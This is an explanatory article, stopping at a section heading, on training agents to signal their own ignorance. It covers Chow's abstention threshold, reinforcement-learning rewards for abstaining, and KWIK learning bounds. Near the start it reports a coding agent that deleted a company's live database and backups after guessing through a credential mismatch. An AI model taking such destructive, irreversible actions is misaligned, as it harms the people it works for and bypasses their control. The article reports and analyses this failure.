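# Can learning agents be trained to signal their own ignorance reliably?

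## What it means for an agent to signal ignorance

A learning agent signals ignorance when it outputs "I don't know", requests help or reports low confidence instead of acting on a guess. The agent may be an image classifier, a robot, or a language model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have been interested in such signals since at least the 1950s, when work on pattern recognition began to treat declining to answer as a choice with its own penalty. Language models have made the problem more urgent because they produce fluent, specific text whether or not it has any basis.

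In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

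The same failure does more harm when the agent acts. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch during routine work in a test environment at the software company PocketOS. The agent then deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account PC Gamer reported. Futurism quoted a message in which, according to Crane, the agent admitted that it had guessed and "should have asked you first". Because the message was written afterwards, it is poor evidence of what happened inside the model at the time, but it describes the error correctly.

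In both cases, the agent answers when ignorant. An agent can avoid that error entirely by never answering, so the opposite error, abstaining when able to answer, matters just as much. Abstention here means declining to answer or act, and is written ⊥ in formulas. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of abstention in language models, defines it broadly to include caveats, requests for clarification and partial answers as well as a plain "I don't know". It excludes refusals on grounds of safety, policy or copyright. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, includes human values among the reasons to abstain, but a model's refusal to help with a crime doesn't show what the model knows.

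### Questions the agent cannot answer and questions nobody can

Suppose a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Nobody can answer that question as posed, so the chatbot should ask for the weight. Kirichenko and colleagues, who use this example, classify such questions as "underspecified context" and separate them from questions whose answer is unknown, where no further detail would help. If science has not settled a question, the chatbot should explain that it is still open.

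OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers behind the PGGB example, and gave three different dates, all wrong. This question has an answer, and Kalai knows it. The ignorance is the chatbot's, and another model with better data or a search tool might answer correctly.

The difference matters for training. A trainer can label the dog question "abstain" once for all models, but the right label for the birthday question depends on the model and changes if that model learns the date. The trainer therefore has to find out what each model can already answer, for instance by sampling several replies and checking them. A model could also learn to spot badly posed questions and still guess dates confidently.

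An agent can also be ignorant without signalling it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) examined reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on problems with no solution. The models often failed to abstain, even though their internal states carried information about whether a problem was solvable. In such cases, training only has to get the model to express information it already has.

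### When answering pays

Whether an agent should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on how much a mistake costs. Give a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −λ, where λ is the error penalty. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, note that a growing line of work now trains language models directly on this rule. If the agent's answer is correct with probability q, then answering earns on average

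q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when (1 + λ)q exceeds λ, that is, when

q > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is known as Chow's threshold. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 founded the subject. With λ = 0 the threshold is zero, so the agent should always guess. Most popular language-model tests grade this way, and Kalai and colleagues blame this grading for many confident errors. With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with λ = 4 it is 0.8. At λ = 4, an agent that is right 60% of the time and answers anyway loses an average of one point per question (0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1).

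The same rule appears in several forms in the literature. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a loss of 1 to an error and c to an abstention, so the agent answers when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. The two notations are related by λ = (1 − c)/c, so c = 0.2 corresponds to λ = 4 and again gives a threshold of 0.8. Kalai and colleagues instead give credit for abstention. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit and errors earn none, guessing has the higher expected score when the probability of being right exceeds 75%, the same threshold as at λ = 3.

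An invented example shows how the penalty affects behaviour. Suppose an agent faces 100 questions, and its chance of being correct is 0.9 on 40 of them, 0.6 on another 30, and 0.2 on the remaining 30. The table gives the expected results if the agent knows these chances and follows Chow's rule. Coverage is the share of questions the agent answers.

| λ | Threshold | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Total score | Score if it answers everything |
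|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 70% | 54 | 16 | 38 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 40% | 36 | 4 | 20 | −100 |

Over-abstention means abstaining where the chance of being correct is above the threshold. An agent that skips the 30 middling questions at λ = 1 over-abstains and gives up 6 points, but at λ = 4 skipping them saves it 30 points. Whether a model is too cautious therefore depends on the penalty, which in turn depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues observe that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Abstaining also has drawbacks. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) give the example of a doctor who orders more laboratory tests before making a diagnosis, which takes time and money but usually does much less harm than a wrong diagnosis would.

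Test designers who cannot observe q often use questions labeled as answerable or unanswerable instead. Kirichenko and colleagues report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and check it against precision, the share of its abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions. The check is needed because a model that always abstains has perfect recall.

Chow's rule takes q as given, but a real agent has to estimate it. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician Dawid, use the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%. Calibration alone does not produce good abstention. In the example above, an agent that reports 60% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of its 100 answers would be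 correct, but it cannot tell its strong questions from its weak ones. At λ = 4 it would abstain on every question and score 0 instead of 20.

Good abstention does not strictly need calibration either. *Classification with Rejection* points out that when the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The agent only has to judge correctly whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Calibrated numbers add flexibility, because a user can apply any penalty to them afterwards, provided they also separate questions the agent is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong.

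### How reinforcement learning turns a score into behaviour

A language model's tendency to abstain comes from its training, not from calculating q and applying Chow's rule. Developers first train the model to predict text and then adjust it, often by reinforcement learning. In each round, the model samples answers to a prompt, a checking program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more probable. Training for abstention typically uses a ternary reward, with separate levels for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

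The usual family of algorithms, policy gradient methods, treats the model as a policy π that assigns a probability π(o | x) to each response o to a prompt x. An update moves the parameters along the average of

A(o) × ∇ log π(o | x),

where the gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes o more probable. The advantage A(o) measures how much better o scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Only sampled responses take part. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, remark that a model which never samples a correct solution gives reinforcement learning nothing to improve on. The same goes for abstention: if "I don't know" never turns up among the samples, no reward for it can take effect.

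"Better than expected" requires an expectation. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original experiments, and uses the group's average score as the baseline:

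Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

In a group of four at λ = 4, two correct answers, one abstention and one wrong answer score 1, 1, 0 and −4, with a mean of −0.5. Before the division, the abstention's advantage is 0.5, so the update makes abstaining more likely. If the wrong answer were correct instead, the mean would be 0.75 and the abstention's advantage would be −0.75, so the update would make abstaining less likely. The group's mean therefore serves as an estimate of whether answering scores better than abstaining on that prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when every sample in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, even if every answer was wrong.

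Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and it changes how much each prompt counts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, considers a group of eight that splits 7–1. With scores of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division roughly triples every advantage. In a group that splits 4–4, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division only doubles them. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the general factor as 1/√(p(1 − p)) for a prompt that the model gets right with probability p. The factor is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so very easy and very hard prompts gain weight relative to those in the middle.

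Liu and colleagues called this a difficulty bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that keeps the subtraction but drops the division. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) compared the two versions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Dropping the division raised the model's score for faithful expression of uncertainty by an average of 0.06 across tasks.

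Many training runs also include a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from which training started. The quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − β × D(π ‖ π_ref),

where D is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of log(π(o | x)/π_ref(o | x)), and β sets the strength; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Liu and colleagues explain the purpose. When a second model supplies the scores, those scores are trustworthy only for text resembling what that model saw in its own training, and the penalty keeps the policy near such text. A program that checks answers against a key has no such weakness, so some developers set β to zero. For a model that starts out answering nearly everything, the penalty also serves, in principle, as a brake on drifting into silence.

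### What "reliably" could mean

In the strictest sense, signaling ignorance requires a proved bound on the agent's performance. In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which dates from 2008, every answer must be accurate, and the learner may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. Cortes and colleagues prove a looser guarantee for a learner that chooses among a finite set of strategies for predicting and abstaining. Its expected total loss exceeds that of the best single strategy by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, even when an adversary picks the inputs. Such results apply to every case that meets their assumptions, and only to those cases.

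Most experiments on language models test for a good average score on questions like those in training, which is a weaker standard. But a model can score well on average while its errors are concentrated in one kind of question. Kirichenko and colleagues ran 20 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, on 20 datasets and found recall close to perfect on one collection of unanswerable questions and close to zero on a set of medical cases with missing information. The high recall on the first collection doesn't help a user who asks medical questions.

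People who deploy agents mostly want a third thing, sensible abstention on inputs unlike any in training. Wen and colleagues list it as an open question whether the ability to abstain can carry over from one task or domain to another. An agent is most likely to be ignorant about unfamiliar inputs, and training has given it the least feedback about when to stop on them. No training set can include every credential mismatch that a coding agent will meet on a customer's servers, and a high average score on trivia questions is weak evidence that the agent will ask before it deletes anything.

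## Guarantees when no wrong answer is allowed

Chow's threshold, λ/(1 + λ), approaches 1 as the error penalty λ grows. At λ = 99 an agent should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right, and with an infinite penalty only when it cannot be wrong. "Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning is this extreme case. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes it as learning with an infinite penalty for errors and a finite penalty for abstentions. Li, Littman and Walsh named and defined the framework in *Knows What It Knows* (2008), but Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, trace the idea to 1988 work on "reliable learning".

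Nearly all the difficulty of KWIK learning comes from combining the ban on wrong answers with a limit on abstentions.

### The KWIK protocol

The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate rules that each give an output for every input. The environment picks the true rule, h*, from H without revealing it. Both are given ε, the largest error an answer may have, and δ, the largest acceptable chance that the whole run fails. Each round has four steps.

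1. The environment chooses an input x. It may choose adversarially, using everything the learner has done so far.
2. The learner outputs an answer or ⊥.
3. An answer must lie within ε of the true value y = h*(x). One answer outside that range makes the entire run a failure.
4. After ⊥, the learner observes y or a noisy version of it. After an answer, it observes nothing.

The learner meets the standard if runs fail with probability at most δ and the number of abstentions in a run never exceeds a bound B(ε, δ). Li and colleagues want B to grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. The bound does not depend on the length of the run, so if B is 19, the learner abstains at most 19 times in a million rounds and, unless the run fails, gets everything else right. But nobody can tell when the last abstention will come, because an input that causes one can arrive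 arbitrarily late.

Guarantees that allow no wrong answers build on two older frameworks. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner first studies labeled examples and then must predict accurately on new ones from the same source. In mistake-bound learning, it must answer every time and may be wrong only a limited number of times.

| Framework | Inputs | When the learner sees the truth | What the guarantee limits |
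|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | Random, from one fixed distribution | During an initial training phase | Errors after training |
| Mistake-bound | Adversarial | After each mistake | Total number of mistakes |
| KWIK | Adversarial | After each abstention | Total number of abstentions, with no wrong answers |

The KWIK guarantee holds even for adversarial inputs, which makes it useful for an agent that acts. An agent's choices affect its later inputs, so those inputs do not come from a fixed distribution, and a PAC guarantee does not cover them. KWIK is also stricter than mistake-bound learning. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) gives a short proof that any KWIK learner makes at most B mistakes if it guesses wherever it would have abstained. No similar conversion turns a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner, because a mistake-bound learner may be unable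 to identify which of its answers are doubtful.

### Which costs do the data settle?

Li and colleagues introduce the framework with a small navigation task. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a destination by one of three routes. Each edge of the map has three numbers that the agent can see, and the cost of crossing the edge is a weighted sum of them. The agent does not know the weights, which are [1, 2, 0], and learns an edge's cost only by crossing it. The three routes share four edges, each with the numbers [1, 1, 1] and a cost of 3, and differ only at the end.

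The agent first tries the middle route, which has the fewest edges. It observes a cost of 3 for [1, 1, 1] and 1 for [1, 0, 0]. The first weight must therefore be 1, and the other two must add up to 2. Any weights of the form [1, 2 − t, t] fit these observations exactly.

| Route | Edges after the shared stretch | True cost | Cost implied by the first trip | Cost if the agent guesses t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
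| Top | [0, 0, 1], [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 12 + 2t | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1], [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

An ordinary regression program must choose a value of t, and [1, 1, 1] is a natural choice of weights. These weights make the middle route look cheapest, so the agent takes it on every later trip. Those trips give no information about t, so the guess never improves and the agent overpays by 1 each time. The fitted model matches all of its data exactly, so nobody could detect the mistake from the training error.

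A KWIK learner checks which costs the same data determine. For the bottom route, it needs the cost of an edge with vector [0, 1, 1]. This vector equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], so the edge costs 3 − 1 = 2 whatever t is. For the top route, it needs the cost of edges with vector [0, 0, 1]. No combination of the observed vectors produces this one, so the learner outputs ⊥. The agent provisionally assumes that such edges cost nothing, takes the top route on the second trip, and observes that the assumption was correct. It now knows that t = 0 and therefore knows every cost on the map.

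The same check works when each edge has d numbers instead of three. Each trip either follows a lowest-cost route or crosses an edge whose vector of numbers is linearly independent of all those seen before, which can happen at most d times. As a pure prediction problem, this is noiseless linear regression, which has a KWIK bound of d.

### Ruling out hypotheses

The enumeration algorithm works for any finite hypothesis class H when observations are free of noise. It maintains the version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with all observations so far. If every hypothesis in this set makes the same prediction for a new input, the learner gives that answer, which must be right because the true rule is in the set. If any predictions differ, the learner abstains, observes the truth and deletes every hypothesis that predicted wrongly. Each abstention deletes at least one hypothesis and never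 the true one, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with a group of regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight, but doesn't know which regulars have these roles. With 5 regulars there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 19 abstentions. A learner that memorised the outcome for each guest list might abstain 32 times, once for every possible group. With 20 regulars, the maximum is 379 abstentions for enumeration and 1,048,576 for memorisation.

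The five regulars are Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve. On the first night Ann and Ben come. Some hypotheses predict a fight and others do not, so the learner abstains. A fight breaks out, which means that the instigator is Ann or Ben and the peacemaker is one of the other three. This leaves six of the original 20 hypotheses. On the second night Ann and Cal come. The six hypotheses give different predictions, so the learner abstains again. There is no fight, which leaves four hypotheses. On the third night Dee and Eve come. The learner has never seen this group and still does not know who the instigator is, but it can safely answer "no fight" because neither Dee nor Eve is the instigator in any of the four remaining hypotheses.

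The figure of 19 is an upper bound that the learner can never reach. The first abstention rules out at least four of the original 20 hypotheses, because any group on which they disagree splits off at least that many.

A learner may need only a few abstentions even when the hypothesis class is infinite. Suppose the rule gives the distance from any point on a plane to one hidden location. The first observation puts the location somewhere on a circle, and a second normally narrows it to two candidate points. The learner can then answer correctly for any input on the line through the first two inputs, because both candidates are equally far from every point on that line. A third observation off the line identifies the location, so three abstentions are enough. The number of abstentions depends on how quickly observations rule out hypotheses, which is often hard to judge from the size of the class.

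KWIK learners can also be combined. Suppose the true rule is either the distance from a hidden point on a number line, |x − c|, or a straight line, and a separate KWIK learner handles each possibility. Li and colleagues give both learners the observations 2 → 2 and 8 → 4, which leave each with exactly one rule that fits. For the input 1, neither learner abstains, but the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 5/3. The combined learner abstains because they disagree, is shown the correct answer, 3, and discards the straight line. With k learners, the number of abstentions is at most the total for the individual learners, plus k − 1 to settle disagreements.

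### What noise does to the bounds

When observations are noisy, one observation no longer rules out a hypothesis, and the learner has to abstain long enough to average the noise away. The simplest case is a biased coin whose probability of heads the learner must estimate to within ε. It abstains on each of the first T tosses, then answers with the observed frequency for ever after. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that

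T = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

tosses are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is 50 × ln 40, or 185 abstentions after rounding up. Without noise, one would do. Reducing δ to 0.001 raises the number only to 381, while reducing ε to 0.01 raises it to 18,445. Extra confidence is cheap in this setting and extra precision is expensive.

Noisy linear regression is much harder. Li and colleagues report a bound that grows as d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, for an algorithm that Strehl and Littman published in 2008. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) improved this to about d/ε⁴. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants as well, the bound falls from ten million to a hundred thousand.

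Their algorithm replaces the exact check from the navigation task with a matter of degree. It maintains the matrix

Q = (I + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over past inputs, and it abstains when the length of the vector Qx is at least some threshold α₀. If the learner has seen the same input of length 1 k times and nothing else, Qx for that input has length 1/(1 + k). With α₀ = 0.01 the learner would answer after 100 observations. For an input at right angles to everything seen so far, Qx still has length 1, so the learner abstains.

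The bound on abstentions follows from the trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace starts at d and stays positive. Because inputs have length at most 1, each abstention lowers the trace by at least α₀²/2, so there are fewer than 2d/α₀² abstentions. Accuracy to within ε requires a threshold α₀ of roughly ε², which makes the bound roughly d/ε⁴.

The other half of the proof, which shows that the answers are accurate, assumes that the learner updates Q after every input, including those it answered. A learner under the KWIK protocol sees the truth only after abstaining, so the improvement relies on extra feedback. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) cites a corrected version of the paper from December 2009.

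The bound improves further against a weaker adversary. Balsubramani reports a bound of about d/ε², again without logarithmic factors, when the environment must fix all its inputs in advance. In the example above, that would be about a thousand. An agent that acts usually cannot rely on this assumption, because its actions affect what it sees.

### "Unknown" as a reason to explore

When the agent in the navigation task did not know something, it explored to find out. Li and colleagues intended this use from the start. They took the definition from a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that already separated known from unknown parts of the environment, and they wanted to state exactly what those algorithms required of a learner.

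Rmax, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, is the standard example. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and treats a state as unknown until the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. It then plans as if every unknown state gave the maximum possible reward forever. Modi and colleagues explain that this works because the agent either stays in known states, where its estimates are accurate and its behaviour is therefore close to optimal, or reaches an unknown state and gathers data there. Since the number of unknown states is limited, the agent can behave badly only a limited number of times.

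In an invented case, an agent chooses between two slot machines that pay 1 or 0. It knows that the first pays 60% of the time and knows nothing about the second. Under Rmax, the agent treats the second as always paying and plays it until the estimate is good enough, which takes 185 plays at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the second machine pays 20% of the time, the agent has by then lost about 74 points compared with playing the first throughout, and it switches to the first for good. If the second machine pays 90% of the time, the agent keeps playing it and earns about 0.3 points more per play than it would from the first.

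KWIK learning generalises the counting, because any learner that meets its definition can supply the label "unknown" for an Rmax-style planner to use. For an environment with n states and m actions, Li and colleagues treat each transition probability as a separate coin and obtain a bound on abstentions that grows as (n²m/ε²) ln(nm/δ). With 10 states and 4 actions there are 400 coins. To keep the total failure probability at 0.05, the estimate for each coin may fail with probability only 0.05/400, which takes 485 observations per coin, or 194,000 abstentions in total. Each move gives an observation for 10 coins, so 19,400 well-distributed moves would be enough. This is a lot for such a small environment, and most of the later work looks for structure that lets an agent generalise from one state to another.

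Walsh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated stock-trading task with three sectors of two stocks each, running each of six methods 20 times for 250 steps. The two methods built on their regression algorithm learned fastest. Ordinary regression with occasional random moves, a common way to explore, failed to find the correct model. One of the two fastest methods never outputs ⊥. It starts with such high estimates of every reward that the agent favors unfamiliar choices until the data bring the estimates down. It did about as well as the other, which marks states as unknown. An agent can therefore explore well without explicitly signaling its ignorance, as long as that ignorance leads it to try unfamiliar choices.

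That limits what we can conclude about caution from these results. Modi and colleagues motivate their work with the choice of treatments for patients, but their algorithm treats a patient's state as maximally rewarding when the learner cannot predict a treatment's effects. Most hospitals would want the agent to leave the decision to a doctor instead. The guarantee does not help here either, because it counts suboptimal episodes and gives a slightly slow recovery the same weight as a death. The learner's ⊥ could trigger a request for help, as some later proposals in AI alignment suggest, but then the proof that the agent eventually behaves well would not apply without changes.

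### Classes that take too many abstentions

Suppose a safe opens with only one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit codes, and a learner must say whether each code it sees is the right one. Learning theorists call this the class of singletons. A mistake-bound learner can say "no" every time until it makes its one mistake, which reveals the code. Until it knows the right code, a KWIK learner must abstain on every new code, because that code might be the right one. Sayedi and colleagues show that in the worst case it abstains 2ⁿ − 1 times to avoid a single mistake, which is 1,048,575 abstentions for n = 20.

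If the code were random, "no" would be the right answer to the first question with a probability above 99.9999%, but the KWIK learner still has to abstain. The allowed failure probability δ hardly helps, because the environment picks the code adversarially, and a learner that reliably says "no" to some unseen code will fail when that code is the right one.

The same problem arises beyond safes, for example in learning conjunctions. A conjunction is a rule such as "the patient has symptoms 1, 4 and 7", built from a set of n yes-or-no variables. Li and colleagues note that a mistake-bound learner can learn this class with at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need to abstain a number of times that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2). For 40 variables, that is at most 41 mistakes versus on the order of a million abstentions.

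Sayedi and colleagues also show that for many classes no learner can improve on enumeration's bound of |H| − 1 abstentions. Cut-offs are one such class. Suppose a patient's highest safe dose is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, and the learner must say whether a given dose is safe. If the doses it is asked about descend from 1,023, each "unsafe" rules out just one of the 1,024 possibilities, and the learner may abstain 1,023 times. A learner that goes with the majority of the surviving hypotheses would make at most 10 mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Allowing even one mistake sharply reduces the number of abstentions, but it gives up KWIK's attractive guarantee that the learner never answers wrongly.

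These are worst cases, and a real sequence of questions may be much easier. If the doses arrived in random order, the learner would soon know roughly where the cut-off lies and could answer most questions. The theorem's guarantee doesn't reflect this because it has to hold for every sequence.

Enumeration also has to keep track of every surviving hypothesis, and a class with 2ⁿ members quickly outgrows any computer's memory as n increases. Balsubramani points out that some classes have enough structure to avoid this problem. For example, with the linear rules in the navigation task, storing at most d observations is enough to represent infinitely many surviving weight vectors.

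### Is there a dimension for KWIK learning?

In the older frameworks, a single number measures how hard a class is to learn. This number is the VC dimension for learning from random inputs and the Littlestone dimension for mistake-bound learning. In 2008, Li and colleagues had no such number for KWIK learning. They listed examples of learnable classes instead and left finding a dimension as an open problem.

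On yes-or-no questions without noise, a learner that may never be wrong has to abstain whenever two surviving hypotheses disagree, so enumeration is the best possible strategy. In the worst case, the number of abstentions is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the surviving hypotheses still disagree about each new input. This is 2ⁿ − 1 for the safe and 1,023 for the doses.

*Online Learning with Abstention* cites a 2016 analysis by Zhang and Chaudhuri of learners that may abstain and also make a fixed number of mistakes. Their extended Littlestone dimension measures how many abstentions a class requires for a given number of mistakes. When no mistakes are allowed, it covers exactly the noise-free yes-or-no case. The open problem of 2008 is broader, since KWIK learning also includes real-valued outputs and noisy observations, where ε and δ apply. The dimension therefore answers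 the question for the simplest kind of KWIK problem, but the answer does not carry over directly to the coin or to noisy regression.

### When the true rule is not in the class

Every guarantee so far assumes that the problem is realizable, meaning that the true rule lies in the hypothesis class. The bar problem violates this assumption if Ben and Eve are both instigators, Cal is the peacemaker, and the learner's class contains only rules with a single instigator. The first two nights go as before, with a fight between Ann and Ben and a quiet evening with Ann and Cal. On the third night, Dee and Eve come, and all four surviving hypotheses again predict "no fight", but Eve starts one.

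The learner had no uncertainty about its wrong answer, and it won't learn from the error, because the protocol reveals the truth only after an abstention. It will give the same wrong answer every time Dee and Eve come in together. It could detect the problem only if the truth revealed after some later abstention eliminated every remaining hypothesis. Sayedi and colleagues instead reveal the truth in every round. This makes no difference as long as every answer is right, because the truth only confirms the learner's answer, but here it would expose the error on the same night.

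Li and colleagues' definition makes matters worse in one respect, because the limit on abstentions applies even when the true rule lies outside the class, although the answers may then be inaccurate. A learner with the wrong class therefore also runs out of "I don't know" responses, and afterwards it answers everything.

Walsh and colleagues' regression algorithm has the same weakness in a less obvious form. Its decision to abstain depends on Qx, and Q contains only past inputs, not their outputs. If the true relationship is curved, the learner's straight-line predictions may fit badly, but this does not affect Q. The test assumes that a linear rule is correct and measures how much data the learner has in a given direction.

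Li and colleagues left the unrealizable case as another open problem. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) addressed it by allowing some gap between the truth and the best rule the learner can represent, which theorists call the agnostic setting. As in the original theory, an efficient KWIK learner in this setting yields an efficient reinforcement learning agent. But they also found that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. According to Modi and colleagues, who cite this work, the bound becomes exponential in the number of input dimensions, d, even for linear rules. The same class needs only d abstentions in the realizable case without noise.

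Modi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a setting where a patient's measurements determine how the patient responds to treatment. Assuming only that similar patients respond similarly, they proved that every algorithm with a guarantee of this kind needs a number of suboptimal episodes that grows exponentially with the number of measurements. When they assumed instead that each patient's response is a weighted mixture of a few basic patterns, with known weights, a polynomial number was enough. They acknowledge that the algorithm's success depends on that assumption being true, and its "I don't know" responses won't show if it is false.

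## Guarantees that trade wrong answers against abstentions

A KWIK learner facing the safe with 20-bit codes may have to abstain more than a million times to avoid a single wrong "no", which few users would accept. In 2010 Sayedi and colleagues allowed the learner up to k mistakes and worked out how many abstentions it then needs. The true rule must still lie in the hypothesis class H, and the environment may still choose the inputs adversarially, but the learner now sees the correct answer after every round.

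### What one mistake buys

Suppose the learner is allowed one mistake. For each input, it counts how many hypotheses in the version space give each answer. If the smaller group has at least √|H| hypotheses, the learner abstains. Otherwise it gives the larger group's answer. After each abstention, the correct answer eliminates one of the groups, and so at least √|H| hypotheses. This can happen at most √|H| times. After a mistake, only the smaller group survives, which has fewer than √|H| hypotheses. The learner then switches to enumeration, which needs fewer than √|H| further abstentions. In total, it abstains at most 2√|H| times.

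With 1,024 possible cut-offs for a safe dose and questions that descend from 1,023, enumeration may abstain 1,023 times. Under the new rule the threshold is 32, and only one hypothesis calls the first dose safe, so the learner answers "unsafe". It keeps answering "unsafe" until it reaches the true cut-off, where it makes its one mistake and has a single hypothesis left. An adversary can force an abstention at each question by jumping 32 doses at a time, but the total still cannot exceed 64.

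Sayedi and colleagues point out that this problem is equivalent to a well-known puzzle, in which someone with two identical eggs must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, the only safe method is to go up floor by floor. With two, the person can skip floors until the first egg breaks, then test the skipped floors one at a time with the second. A drop the egg survives corresponds to an abstention, which rules out many possibilities, and a break corresponds to a mistake, which leaves only a few. The best strategy shortens the jumps as the person climbs. In a building with 100 floors, the first drops are from floors 14, 27 and 39, and 14 drops always suffice. For n floors, about √(2n) drops suffice. A learner can likewise lower its threshold as hypotheses are ruled out, and it then abstains at most about √(2|H|) times, or 45 times for the doses.

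A budget of k mistakes corresponds to k + 1 eggs, and the general bound on abstentions is

(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)).

For a class with a million hypotheses, this gives the following limits. The row for one mistake uses the refined threshold instead of the general formula, which would give 2,000.

| Mistakes allowed | Maximum abstentions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
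| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

In the last row the learner simply follows the majority every time.

Allowing one mistake cuts the worst-case number of abstentions by almost a million. Allowing a second cuts it by about 1,100 more, and a third by fewer than 200. The best limit depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with an abstention. If one mistake does as much harm as 500 abstentions, the worst-case total is equivalent to 1,914 abstentions with a limit of one mistake, 1,300 with two and 1,626 with three, so two is best. KWIK's complete ban on mistakes is worthwhile only if one mistake does more harm than about 998,600 abstentions. A designer who chooses KWIK for this class implicitly claims that every mistake is that harmful, which is true of only some.

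### Learning without counting hypotheses

Counting camps becomes impossible when H has 2ⁿ members. For some classes there is a shortcut. Suppose a diner has a reaction to any dish that contains at least one of several culprits, and there are 20 possible ingredients. Learning theorists call such a rule a monotone disjunction. The learner sorts the ingredients into known culprits, cleared ingredients and undecided ones. It answers "reaction" if a dish contains a known culprit and "no reaction" if every ingredient is cleared. In the remaining cases, it counts the undecided ingredients:

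- If there is exactly one, the learner abstains, and the truth settles the status of that ingredient.
- If there are two or more, it answers "reaction". If that is wrong, the truth clears all of them at once.

The learner therefore settles one ingredient with each abstention and at least two with each mistake. With n ingredients, a learner that makes M mistakes abstains at most n − 2M times, and M cannot exceed n/2. For 20 ingredients, it could make ten mistakes and never abstain, or make four mistakes and abstain 12 times. A learner that always answers may make 20 mistakes. The abstaining learner's mistakes are all false alarms, because it never calls a dish harmless unless it has cleared every ingredient. The bound counts false alarms and missed reactions equally, so it understates how useful this learner would be to the diner.

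Sayedi and colleagues give a second version that makes at most n/3 mistakes but abstains more. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013), in *Learning Disjunctions*, later developed efficient algorithms with a near-optimal tradeoff. For linear rules that separate the two labels by a clear margin, the learner can draw random hypotheses from the version space and check how they split, instead of counting.

### When abstaining hides the answer

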